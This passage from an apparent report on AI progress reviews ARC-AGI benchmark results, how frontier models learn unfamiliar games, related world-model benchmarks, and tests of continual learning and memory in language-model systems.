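The table below gives some of the main results from Chollet and colleagues, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), and ARC Prize's *Results* page. Competition entries ran offline on limited hardware, and commercial models were tested on a different set of hidden puzzles, so small differences in score between the two groups mean little.

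| System | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition winner | 2020 | 20% | 1.6% | Program search |
| The ARChitects | 2024 | 53.5% | 2.5% | Test-time training |
| OpenAI o3, preview | Late 2024 | 76% to 88% | – | Written reasoning |
| NVARC | 2025 | – | 24% | Test-time training, synthetic puzzles |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Early 2026 | 96% | 84.6% | Written reasoning |
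| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | Written reasoning |

**Program search** tries combinations of operations until one reproduces all the demonstrations. The one-row puzzle needs about four operations: find the grey blocks, pick the longest, read the colour of the first cell and recolour. A library of 100 operations gives 100⁴, or 100 million, sequences of four and a trillion sequences of six. People wrote the operations, and the computer only searched for combinations of them. Using this method, the 2020 entries together solved 49% of the hidden set. The method fails on ARC-AGI-2 mainly because the puzzles there need longer combinations.

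Larger language models did little at first to raise scores on ARC-AGI-1. Developers scaled them up more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but the best scores stayed at around 34%, so more data and size alone were evidently not enough.

Test-time training added an operation that a base language model cannot perform by itself. Before answering, the system briefly trains on the puzzle's demonstrations, which changes its weights to suit that puzzle. The 2025 winner, NVARC, built on the same method and mainly added data, in the form of many artificial puzzles.

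**Written reasoning** brought models closer to what people do. A reasoning model proposes a rule, compares it with the demonstrations and revises it if they don't match. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues call this a refinement loop in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). It relies on verification and backtracking, two of the behaviours that Gandhi and colleagues added to Llama. By contrast, the difference between o3's two scores reflects search, because the same model went from 76% to 88% when the estimated cost per puzzle rose from $200 to $20,000. Similarly, an outside company's harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% with further rounds of refinement, at 38 times the cost.

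The rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores during 2026 is harder to explain. Better reasoning, more search and dense training on similar puzzles could all have contributed, and the scores alone are not enough to determine how much each did.

Results from one small system suggest that abstraction may need very little knowledge. CompressARC has only 76,000 weights, which are set randomly at the start of each puzzle. It trains for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone to find the shortest description of it, and solves 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 set. This equals the 2020 winner's score without using a library of operations or any other puzzles, though the designers built some helpful assumptions into the network.

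### Frontier systems and people

Frontier systems now do better on these puzzles than most people. Vahdati and colleagues report that an average online worker solves 77% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and an average test-taker about 60% of ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6.2 scores far above both averages, though groups of people collectively still solve every puzzle. In early 2026, Vahdati and colleagues found that every method scored much lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and they took this as a sign of fundamental limits in recombination. GPT-6.2's score drops by less than three points, but smaller models can still drop steeply. Inkling 2 Mini, for example, scored 84.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 49.3% on ARC-AGI-2 in November.

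A model may score well on puzzles with one or two test grids without inferring the exact rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best open-weight model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but no model got all ten right on as many as 24% of the puzzles. If a model always either inferred the exact rule or got every grid wrong, the two percentages would be about equal. So on many puzzles, the models probably inferred a rule that worked for only some of the grids. They were worst at counting, putting things in order and judging whether things were the same.

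Mondorf and colleagues also looked inside the models and found that puzzles requiring the same operation, such as moving, removing or recolouring an object, produced similar internal patterns even when their complete rules were very different. This is some evidence that models reuse parts, as Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a mind must. The evidence is only correlational, because nobody disturbed the patterns to see whether the matching operation failed. It would be useful to have equivalent results for the strongest commercial models, which may have far fewer imperfect rules. Testers can also have people grade the rules that models state, as *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) does, because a model can produce a correct grid using an unintended rule.

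Current frontier systems have some capacity for both abstraction and recombination. People are not perfectly systematic either. In the 2023 experiment, they got about a fifth of the phrases wrong, and more when the answers were longer than any they had studied. The remaining differences are of degree. People can learn a miniature language from 14 examples without practising on 100,000 other such languages, although they already have a lifetime of experience with ordinary language. They can also apply a rule throughout a very long task without special software, though they work slowly and need a notebook. SCAN and the ARC grids give the solver every example it needs, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 the solver has to discover the rules by acting.

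## Working out an unfamiliar environment without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small games that come with no examples, rules or stated aim. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC tests, wanted to find out whether a system can learn how an unfamiliar environment works by acting in it. When the games came out on March 25, 2026, every leading AI model scored below 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached the maximum score.

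### Four operations

The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, divides the player's work into exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning with execution. They are broader than the operations that solve a matrix puzzle, but each has its own input, output and likely failure:

| Operation | Input | Output | Likely failure without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | The available actions and what the player does not yet know | An action that produces new evidence | Repeats moves whose results are already clear |
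| Modelling | The actions so far and their results | Rules that predict what further actions will do | Sees a button rotate an object but does not work out what rotation is for |
| Goal-setting | The rules and any cues on the screen | A future state to aim for | Controls the game well but makes no progress |
| Planning and execution | The rules, the present state and the goal | A sequence of actions, revised when a result is unexpected | Understands the game but takes a wasteful route, or continues with a plan that has failed |

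A single move can serve several of these operations. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played the public games. In 144 successful runs, 64 people took 47.2% of their actions only to pursue a goal, 9.1% only to gather information and 28.4% to do both. For example, one player was trying to connect some shapes while finding out which connections were possible. A tester who sees only the moves would find it hard to tell these purposes apart.

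### What the player sees

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The controls are some combination of five keys, an undo key and cell selection. The player knows which controls are available but not what they do. The prompt for AI models opens with "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest only explains how to reply. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help.

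Like the earlier ARC puzzles, the games rely only on core knowledge priors, which here include simple physics such as gravity and bouncing. They contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things, and they avoid cultural conventions such as green meaning "go". The designers also screened the games for novelty, so that a solution to one would help little in another. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned with new mechanics.

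In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a public game, ls20, in their experiments. No one explains the goal or the rules to the player, who carries a symbol and has to make it match a target before delivering it. One kind of marker rotates the symbol and another changes its colour. Energy is limited, and on level 2 the player depends on refuelling stations that work only once. By level 5 the marker that rotates the symbol is moving, so the player also has to time the contact.

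The designers generally required that random moves complete a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. They allowed exceptions for opening levels, such as the first level of ls20, which random play completes about once in 355 attempts.

### Scoring by actions

A system could complete many levels by trying almost everything, like the exhaustive learner with its row of locks. ARC-AGI-3 penalises this by comparing the number of actions a system uses with the number that people used when they first met the same level. An action is a move that affects the game, so reasoning and calculation between moves are free. The score for a completed level is:

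level score = (human baseline ÷ system's actions)²

Suppose the baseline is 10 actions and the system uses 20. Its efficiency is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5, so it scores 0.5² = 25%. With 100 actions, it would score 1%. Without the squaring, a system that needed twice as many actions as a person would score 50%, which ARC Prize considers too generous. A system that beats the baseline can earn up to 115% on a level. To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline on a level, when completing it would earn only 4%.

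Later levels count for more. The weight of each level is its number, as in this invented six-level game:

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 100% | 4.00 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 100% | 5.00 |
| 6 | 60 | Not completed | 0% | 0.00 |

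The weights add up to 21, so the system scores 12.90 ÷ 21 = 61% for the game. A game's score may not exceed the weighted share of levels completed, here 15 ÷ 21 = 71%, so speed on the early levels cannot fully make up for missing the last one. The total score is the average over all the games.

The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. If an even number of people completed it, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* uses the higher of the two middle numbers. At launch, the baseline was the second-best player's number of actions, and no level could earn more than 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under those rules, one lucky guess could set the baseline, and one weak level could keep an otherwise excellent player below 100%. ARC Prize changed both rules in April, which raised scores by about half a percentage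 point, far too little to explain the later rise.

ARC Prize also reports that humans score 100%, which means only that at least two people solved each game, out of the roughly ten who usually tried it. In the data for the 25 public games, people completed every level in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players solved the easiest game, but only two of 14 solved bp35. Players had at most 30 minutes for each game, and some might have finished with more time. Since the baseline also leaves out anyone who got stuck on a level, a system that scores 100% is doing better than most of the people ARC Prize tested.

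### From below 1% to 100%

The main results come from 55 hidden games, which are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics:

| Date in 2026 | System | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | Below 1% | Standard |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% | Standard |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
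| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Probably Provider Adapter |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model has to decide what to write in its visible notes, and only those notes carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long histories. ARC Prize does not label the harness in its list of results, but the score listed for Astra is from the Provider Adapter, so the 100% for GPT-6.2 probably is too.

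Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses, so differences in training cannot explain the 37-point gap. Astra probably scored lower in the Standard harness because it lost reasoning it still needed. Across reasoning-effort settings, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the Standard harness and at least 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, which supports this explanation. At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter run was also a third cheaper, as one would expect if the model no longer had to repeat its reasoning.

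ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which also has the advantage of treating every company's model alike. But the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human players do not lose their unspoken thoughts after every move. Neither harness tests whether a system remembers a game it played last week.

High scores are also limited to the strongest models. Inkling 2 Small, released in November, solved 81.7% of ARC-AGI-2 but scored 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.8%, respectively. A model can therefore be good at inferring rules from examples chosen for it and still be almost unable to learn a game by playing it.

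### Why GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

Two models from before the rise, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of the models' moves and reasoning. Coding agents compared the recordings with a correct strategy for each public game, and a person checked the findings. The analysis identified three common failures.

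The most common failure was identifying what an action did without working out how it fit into the game as a whole. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and then dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. By the sixth move, Opus had found that one key rotated the bucket and another poured or dipped the paint. It had explored enough to collect the evidence, but it never combined the two facts into a model of the game, and it scored zero.

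The models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle, and used up moves testing controls that did not exist. Its mistake was to keep acting on its analogies. Analogies alone are not harmful, since Liu and colleagues found them in about a quarter of successful human runs and a fifth of successful AI runs. One person took an object for a teleporting pipe from the Mario games, tried it and dropped the idea when it didn't work.

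The third failure was to complete a level without learning from it. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions under the false theory that clicking teleported its character, and the theory happened to work there. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus relied on the theory even more heavily and never recovered. A tester who looked only at the first level would have concluded that Opus understood the game.

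The two models had almost opposite weaknesses. Opus tended to settle on a simple theory too early and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 considered many theories, including correct ones, but did not commit to any. In a game about reflections, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then went on to compare the game with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. This difference is not visible in the models' similar scores, but it matters for improving them. Making Opus slower to accept a theory might help it, while the same change would probably make GPT-5.5 worse. The evidence about GPT-5.5 is a little weaker because its reasoning was not visible in the ordinary tests, so ARC Prize had to run it separately in a mode designed to bring out explanations.

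### What Astra did differently

Astra took notes on each game in a shorthand close to algebra. In a game with extending arms, one note read `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, a plan to change the lengths of the arms coloured 8 and 10. Other notes recorded the coordinates of each control, or the turn number together with the player's position, direction and load. Earlier models had invented similar shorthand, but ARC Prize found Astra's more precise and compact.

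Astra also needed few actions. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. Before launch, ARC Prize had predicted that action efficiency would continue to separate people from machines, because even an AI that could solve a game might have to explore far more than a person would. The prediction still holds for brute-force methods, but it was wrong about frontier models, which tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people.

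There is only indirect evidence that the notes explain the efficiency. The 96% figure comes from the harness in which much of Astra's reasoning is hidden, so nobody can trace its moves back to notes like these. People can also succeed without such precision. Liu and colleagues found rough descriptions, such as "the enemy follows my path" with no mention of its delay, in 50% of successful human runs, but in only 14.3% of successful runs by AI systems in three specialised harnesses.

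When seeking information, people also explored something unfamiliar without a particular theory in mind more often than the AI systems did (40.6% of information-seeking actions versus 10.7%), although another 35.5% of the AI systems' actions mixed several kinds of information-seeking. Both groups tested a specific idea in about 49% of these actions. A language model did most of the classification, so small differences mean little, but the gap in exploration is large. Machines may be able to learn these games without exploring exactly as people do.

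Counting actions also leaves out the cost of computation. Astra learned from less experience than people did, but its run at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 each. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they solved.

### Removing one operation at a time

Zeng and colleagues have more direct evidence about which operations matter. They built a harness called Schema, in which a model writes its understanding of a game as a computer program. The harness checks whether the program correctly predicts the results of all the moves so far. It can then use the program to search for a plan without taking any actions in the game. It carries out the plan one move at a time and stops as soon as a result differs from the prediction. With Schema, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the public games, compared with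 58.7% in an ordinary coding harness.

They then removed or replaced one part at a time, much as Carpenter and colleagues had impaired BETTERAVEN. Claude Opus 4.8 played the ten longest public games, measured by the number of actions people needed:

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No checking against past moves | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| Rules written in prose, not as a program | 58.8% |
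| No stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

Every part contributed. Performance dropped when prose replaced the program, which gives some support to the idea that exact notation helps, though a program can also run and Astra's shorthand cannot. Removing the check made during execution caused the largest drop. In ls20, a model without this check treated the refuelling stations as reusable. It had the evidence it needed to correct this rule but did not stop to do so. It made 42 more moves after the first sign of the error, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy.

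The experiment has two limits. ARC Prize does not treat scores on public games as a measure of progress towards AGI, because the people who build a harness can study those games first. Schema also performs some of the operations in ordinary software, so the results show which operations help a model play, but not which ones Astra carries out internally when it plays without Schema.

### AutumnBench and DiG-bench

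A player can win a game without understanding all of it, as Opus did on its lucky first level. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, tried to measure understanding more directly. Their test, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and sandcastles. The player first explores a world for as long as it likes, with no goal and no reward. It then faces one of three tests:

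- In **prediction**, the player watches a sequence with parts hidden and chooses the missing piece of the last frame from six options.
- In **change detection**, one of the world's rules changes during play, and the player has to report when.
- In **planning**, the player has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five AI models from 2025 on AutumnBench. The best of the five models, o3, scored 27.5%. They later added Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 39.9% overall, with 55.8% for planning, 44.2% for prediction and 19.8% for change detection. The human score was 90.2%, but it is based on the 80th percentile of about 20 attempts at each problem, so it represents good, attentive players rather than the average participant. Opus 4.6 scored no more than 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, so we can infer little from its AutumnBench result about what Astra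 would score on AutumnBench.

The explorers' behaviour is more informative than the totals. People often restarted a world and repeated nearly the same moves with a small variation, which is a sensible way to isolate the effect of one action. They restarted at least once in every world, while Claude 4 Sonnet never restarted in 31 of the 43. The models also had trouble using what they observed. While exploring, o3 triggered 78.4% of the rules, against 92.5% for people, a much smaller gap than the one between their test scores. It apparently saw a good deal of evidence that it did not turn into usable knowledge. In the prediction tests, models often kept to their original rules even after recognising that new observations contradicted them.

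A newer test, *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026), separates discovering the rules from using them. It has 70 games made of short strings of text, each with hidden rules and a hidden aim. At least one person beat each game at the first attempt, though the players were mostly keen puzzle solvers and some needed more than an hour. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model tested on the whole set, beat 50 games, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18. Gemini beat 69 when given a short description of the rules with no advice on strategy, so its difficulty was almost entirely in finding out how the games worked. On the levels that both Gemini and people completed, they took about the same number of steps, with Gemini averaging 46 and people 49. This fits the all-or-nothing pattern that ARC Prize saw in frontier models.

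Battleday and colleagues think ARC-AGI-3 doesn't separate discovery from visual perception. They rewrote five of its games as text, and Gemini beat all five in about as many steps as people took, although it had scored only 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games. ARC Prize had denied that perception was the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game when researchers gave it a suitable harness and left the game's frames unchanged. But Opus still scored 0% on another game with the same harness, so this example does not rule out perceptual difficulties in other games. The text versions don't settle the question either, because turning a picture into text may also do some of the modelling, such as deciding which cells form one object. Difficulties with both perception and discovery probably caused the low scores on ARC-AGI-3 in early 2026.

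Zeng and colleagues later ran Astra on the 21 public DiG-bench games. At maximum effort it beat 19 in a basic harness and all 21 with Schema. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore unlikely to depend on something peculiar to coloured grids.

### What the games leave out

ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system was an AGI, and it does not claim that Astra is one. It describes the games as narrow in scope and format. They are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same result, so a surprising result always means that the player's theory is wrong. In a world with random effects, the player would also have to judge whether the surprise was just chance. AutumnBench partly covers this, since 17 of its 43 worlds have random effects.

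Most effects in ARC-AGI-3 are visible immediately. Liu and colleagues suggest adding hidden states and delayed consequences, so that the player needs evidence from many actions to work out a rule. Longer projects, such as building a sorting machine from parts, would test whether a system can invent useful subgoals and cope with parts that interact unexpectedly.

The games are closed-ended too. A player must discover the goal, but a designer has already chosen it, and the game signals when the player reaches it. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, in which a system would have to decide for itself what was worth achieving.

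## Retaining and building on what was learned

A player can win every ARC-AGI-3 game even if it forgets each one as soon as it ends. People usually keep what they learn and find related things easier to learn afterwards. Continual learning means acquiring knowledge and skills over time, retaining them and using them to learn more. It combines several operations, and a system can be good at some and bad at others.

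Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave language models a job that shows most of these operations. The system answers 40 questions about product reviews in an unfamiliar database with obscure table names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for some other groups, and nobody explains this. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format. To do well on this database and the next one, a system has to perform five operations:

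- Storing an experience, such as the discovery that a laptop listed at 89900 cost $899.
- Extracting what is general in it, here the rule that all electronics prices are in cents.
- Integrating the rule with existing knowledge, so that the system converts the price of a laptop before comparing it with the price of a book.
- Discarding what is outdated, such as the old table names, while keeping whatever still holds.
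- Learning faster later, for example by checking the units first in another unfamiliar database.

A system can also be too quick to discard what it has learned. In another of Asawa and colleagues' tests, the system receives 90 radio scans and reports which channels have transmitters. Some transmitters go silent for long periods, so a system that removes a channel from its list at the first silence will often be wrong.

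### Four forms of memory

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a paper about a benchmark of professional work, describes every kind of continual learning with one formula. Slightly simplified, it is:

(new weights, new saved state) = U(old weights, old saved state, experience)

U is whatever procedure does the updating. The saved state is everything the harness keeps outside the model. A system can therefore learn by changing its weights, its saved state or both.

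Three common forms of memory change only the saved state. With a long context, the model receives its whole history again at each step. With written notes, it receives the notes it wrote earlier. With an external store, software saves many entries and retrieves those that seem relevant. Mem0, one of the stores that Asawa and colleagues tested, retrieved the ten best matches. A fourth form, further training, changes the weights.

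| Operation | Long context | Written notes | Searched store | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing | Complete until space runs out | Only what the model wrote down | Large and exact, but useless if the search misses the entry | Often inexact for single events |
| Extracting | The model repeats it at each reading | The model can do it while writing | Depends on whether the software saves lessons or raw records | Training can do it, given enough varied examples |
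| Integrating | Lasts only while the model reads | Requires revising the notes as a whole | Weak, because entries stay separate | Potentially strong, because the same weights serve many tasks |
| Discarding | Old and new statements remain side by side | The model can edit the note | The software can delete the entry | Hard to limit to one belief |
| Learning faster later | Possible while the history fits | Possible if the notes include methods | Possible if the search finds a relevant method | Possible without looking anything up |

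In the first three forms, most of the processing beyond storage depends on the model's fixed weights, so a stronger model may learn more from the same notes. But a model can only read a limited amount. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long contexts require a lot of computation, can overload a model's attention and will not suffice for tasks that need weeks of accumulated material.

### Catastrophic forgetting

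Changing the weights avoids that limit but can damage earlier learning. Suppose a tiny network predicts delivery times by adding two weights, one for trips across town and one for trips by bicycle. Task A is to predict the time for bicycle trips across town, which take 40 minutes. Both weights start at 0 and receive the same corrections, so each ends training at 20.

Task B is to predict the duration of van trips across town, which take 10 minutes. Only the first weight applies, and training lowers it from 20 to 10. The network now gets B right, but for A it predicts 10 + 20 = 30 minutes.

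Weights of 10 and 30 would have solved both tasks, so the network had enough capacity. Training on B didn't reach those values because it reduced only the error on B. In a large network, many tasks share the same weights, and training on one can severely damage performance on the others. This effect is called catastrophic forgetting, and researchers demonstrated it in 1989.

Mixing some bicycle trips into the training for B would lead the network to the right weights, but someone would have to keep the old examples. Another remedy is to freeze the two weights at 20 and add a third for vans. If the third weight is −10, the prediction for B is 20 − 10 = 10 minutes and the prediction for A stays at 40. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest something similar for language models, where a small added module keeps adjusting to experience. This would protect the original weights, but later lessons could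 still overwrite earlier ones inside the module.

Brains also store many memories in overlapping groups of neurons, usually without such losses. The Transmitter's *How brains prevent 'catastrophic forgetting'* (2026) reports a modelling study that offers one explanation. In the model, inhibiting particular dendrites, the branches through which neurons receive signals, lets new groups form without erasing existing memories. The study shows that brains could prevent forgetting this way, but not that they do.

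### Why GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage

In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5's long-term memory storage, meaning its ability to stably acquire and keep information from recent experience. Four of the ten points were for learning associations, such as linking a name to a face or applying a format agreed earlier in the week. Three were for remembering the gist of a story or event, and three for exact details such as an address. GPT-5 scored zero because its weights did not change during use and its context did not carry over to a new session.

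Hendrycks and colleagues do not accept long contexts or search tools as substitutes for memory. They call these "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system, including its built-in tools. Outsiders often cannot separate the model from the other parts, and people use the whole system. By that rule, a product that saved an address in a note and read it the next day should get credit for remembering it. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that, awkwardly, a model then seems more intelligent in a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

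Recalling an address requires little more than storage. The essay *Continual Learning*, a response to the 2025 assessment, agrees that the missing memory is a serious weakness, and gives the example of a home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week. But the essay argues that even a model with perfect control of an external memory would not be learning continually unless it also refined its internal representations, generalised across tasks and adapted as the world changed.

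This criticism is mostly right. A system could earn many of the ten points by searching a transcript of every session, without learning any general lessons. A few test items come closer to testing learning, such as following a user's corrections without a reminder, but they do not measure whether experience helps the system learn something else. The demand for refined internal representations is harder to defend, because a system might generalise and adapt by rereading its notes.

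### How much systems gained from experience in 2026

Asawa and colleagues measure improvement by running each system on the same problems with and without its earlier experience. They then calculate:

gain = (score with experience − score without it) ÷ (maximum score − score without it)

If a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15 ÷ 0.60 = 25%. The best system in June 2026 did about this well, averaged over six kinds of work that included programming, poker and forecasting disease outbreaks:

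| Form of memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| The model's own notes | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Searched store (Mem0) | – | 20.2% |
| Playbook of lessons (ACE) | – | 8.6% |

In tests by Asawa and colleagues, keeping the full history clearly beat notes with Sonnet, but Mem0 equalled the full history with GPT-5.4. Their conclusion that keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems is therefore a little too strong. Notes lose whatever the model did not write down, which probably also hurt Astra on ARC-AGI-3 when only its visible notes carried forward. The tests also favour long contexts because each contains only tens of problems, far fewer than a worker meets in a year.

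Asawa and colleagues also divided the gains into stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain on the first problem after the environment changes, when only older knowledge can help. Plasticity is the gain on the problems that follow, when the system can learn from new feedback. Sonnet's notes gave the most stability, while the full history and the coding harness Claude Code gave the most plasticity. GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no stability. In the database test, models often failed to discard early false beliefs despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

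Progress since then has been fast on a test from the research organisation Epoch AI. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the test, which uses a little-known board game with 21 objectives. A system plays the opening segment ten times, and its score is the better of the last two attempts. Software condenses the history whenever it reaches a set length, so the system has to write down details to keep them.

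In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported roughly flat scores for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro over 30 attempts. Besides retaining lessons poorly, the models tried few different decks of cards, although the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. A strategy guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more. An outside audit found that the models filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions uncorrected, so they failed both to extract useful lessons and to discard wrong ones.

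Epoch AI estimates learning by comparing the ten-attempt score with the score from a separate run of two attempts. At the time of the July audit, the difference was negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives in one setting, and other frontier models gained two or three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 improve almost as much as people over ten attempts. For people, Epoch AI instead compares final attempts with first attempts. This may exaggerate their improvement, because they knew the first attempts would not count.

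A longer context did not always help in these experiments. When the software condensed the history at 250,000 tokens instead of near the model's limit, GPT-5.5's score rose by 13.3 percentage points, while Claude Fable 5's fell by 11.9.

*Continual Learning Exam* tests agents on 120 longer professional projects, each with five assignments, the later ones building on the earlier ones. In one project, an engineer lists the bug fixes available for a chip design, uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter, and eventually writes warnings for customers. An agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, about 27 on average, before moving on to the next assignment. The best system tested, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the 600 assignments with one try at each, and 47.7% when it got feedback and a second try. With the second try, it finished all five assignments in 28 of the 120 projects.

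These scores partly measure how hard the work is. With a second try, Opus 5 passed 86% of first assignments. Of the tasks still running at each later stage, it passed between 66% and 85%. Its success rate did not fall steadily as more earlier work became relevant, although the harder tasks had probably dropped out by then. The paper acknowledges that isolating the effect of knowledge carried from task to task would require a matching run that resets the agent's memory before each task.

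All 17 configurations in *Continual Learning Exam* had fixed weights, as frontier systems normally do in use. Between sessions, these systems retain only the text and files that the harness saves, including notes about earlier work and written procedures. In products such as Claude Cowork and Codex, people designed the rules for saving and reusing this material, although the agent has some choice over what to keep.

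### Whether general intelligence requires continual learning

One side of the dispute holds that a worker who never improves on the job lacks general intelligence, however much she knew on her first day. Every workplace has its own people, codes and exceptions, and no training could cover them all in advance. A system that forgets them needs someone to brief it again each day, so it hardly learns on its own. *Continual Learning* takes this side, calling the ability to keep learning essential to any meaningful notion of general intelligence.

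Others think long contexts and good notes can serve the same purpose. OpenAI's Greg Brockman holds roughly this view, and it has some support, since engineers also rely on files from last year's projects.

The two sides disagree more about where retention has to happen than about whether it is needed. If AGI means matching the breadth of human competence, it requires some form of continual learning, because people need it for almost every job. The person with profound amnesia may still be intelligent, but she could not do most of those jobs without help. This learning need not change the model's weights, since a definition based on competence doesn't specify the mechanism.

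Experiments are needed to show whether notes are enough in practice. The EBR-bench results have considerably strengthened the case for notes since July. But one attempt takes an experienced person two to four hours, so ten attempts amount to perhaps a week of work. Over several years, a system might accumulate more notes than it could read or keep consistent. To compare notes with changed weights, researchers would have to give two copies of a model the same long experience, then let one keep notes and train the other on that experience. Neither Asawa and colleagues nor *Continual Learning Exam* tested changed weights.

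### A test that separates the operations

Such an experiment would be more informative if it measured each operation separately. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) mentions a benchmark, AgentCL, that uses controlled sequences of tasks to test memory and the ability to combine knowledge from different tasks. A tester could build a simpler sequence around an invented job, such as sorting parcels in a warehouse.

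In warehouse A, parcels from coastal depots go to the cold room unless they contain glass. Everything else goes to the main hall. The system has to discover this from feedback on its choices. Once it has sorted 20 parcels in a row correctly, the tester ends the session and begins four further stages:

| Stage | What the tester does | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Returns to A after many unrelated sessions, with some old parcels and some new ones | Old parcels require only storage, while new ones require the general rule |
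| Interference | Teaches warehouse B, where parcels from inland depots go to the cold room, then returns to A | Whether new learning disrupts the old rule |
| Transfer | Opens warehouse C, with unfamiliar labels but the same kind of rule and exception | Whether earlier learning speeds up later learning |
| Correction | Changes the rule in A so that coastal glass also goes to the cold room, then tests it in a later session | Whether the system discards the old exception, keeps the rest of the rule and works out the consequences |

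At every stage, the tester should give a fresh copy of the system the same parcels. If the fresh copy needs 24 parcels to learn the rule in C and the experienced one needs 9, experience has reduced the number needed by 15, or 62.5%. The tester should also try a warehouse with a completely different kind of rule. If the reduction there is just as large, the system has probably only become used to the format.

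The tester should set the delay by how much new material the system processes, because a saved file does not fade with time. That material should be enough to push the first session out of the context, and the tester should repeat the whole sequence for each form of memory.

A system that sorts the old parcels correctly but fails on similar new ones has probably stored cases without extracting the rule. If it fails after warehouse B and its weights have changed, the cause could be catastrophic forgetting. If it keeps notes, it more likely failed because its rule doesn't specify which warehouse it applies to. After the correction, the tester can ask how much cold-room space tomorrow's delivery will need. A system that now sorts glass correctly but leaves it out of this estimate has replaced the old rule without integrating the new one.

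## Choosing problems, forming new concepts and monitoring one's own thinking

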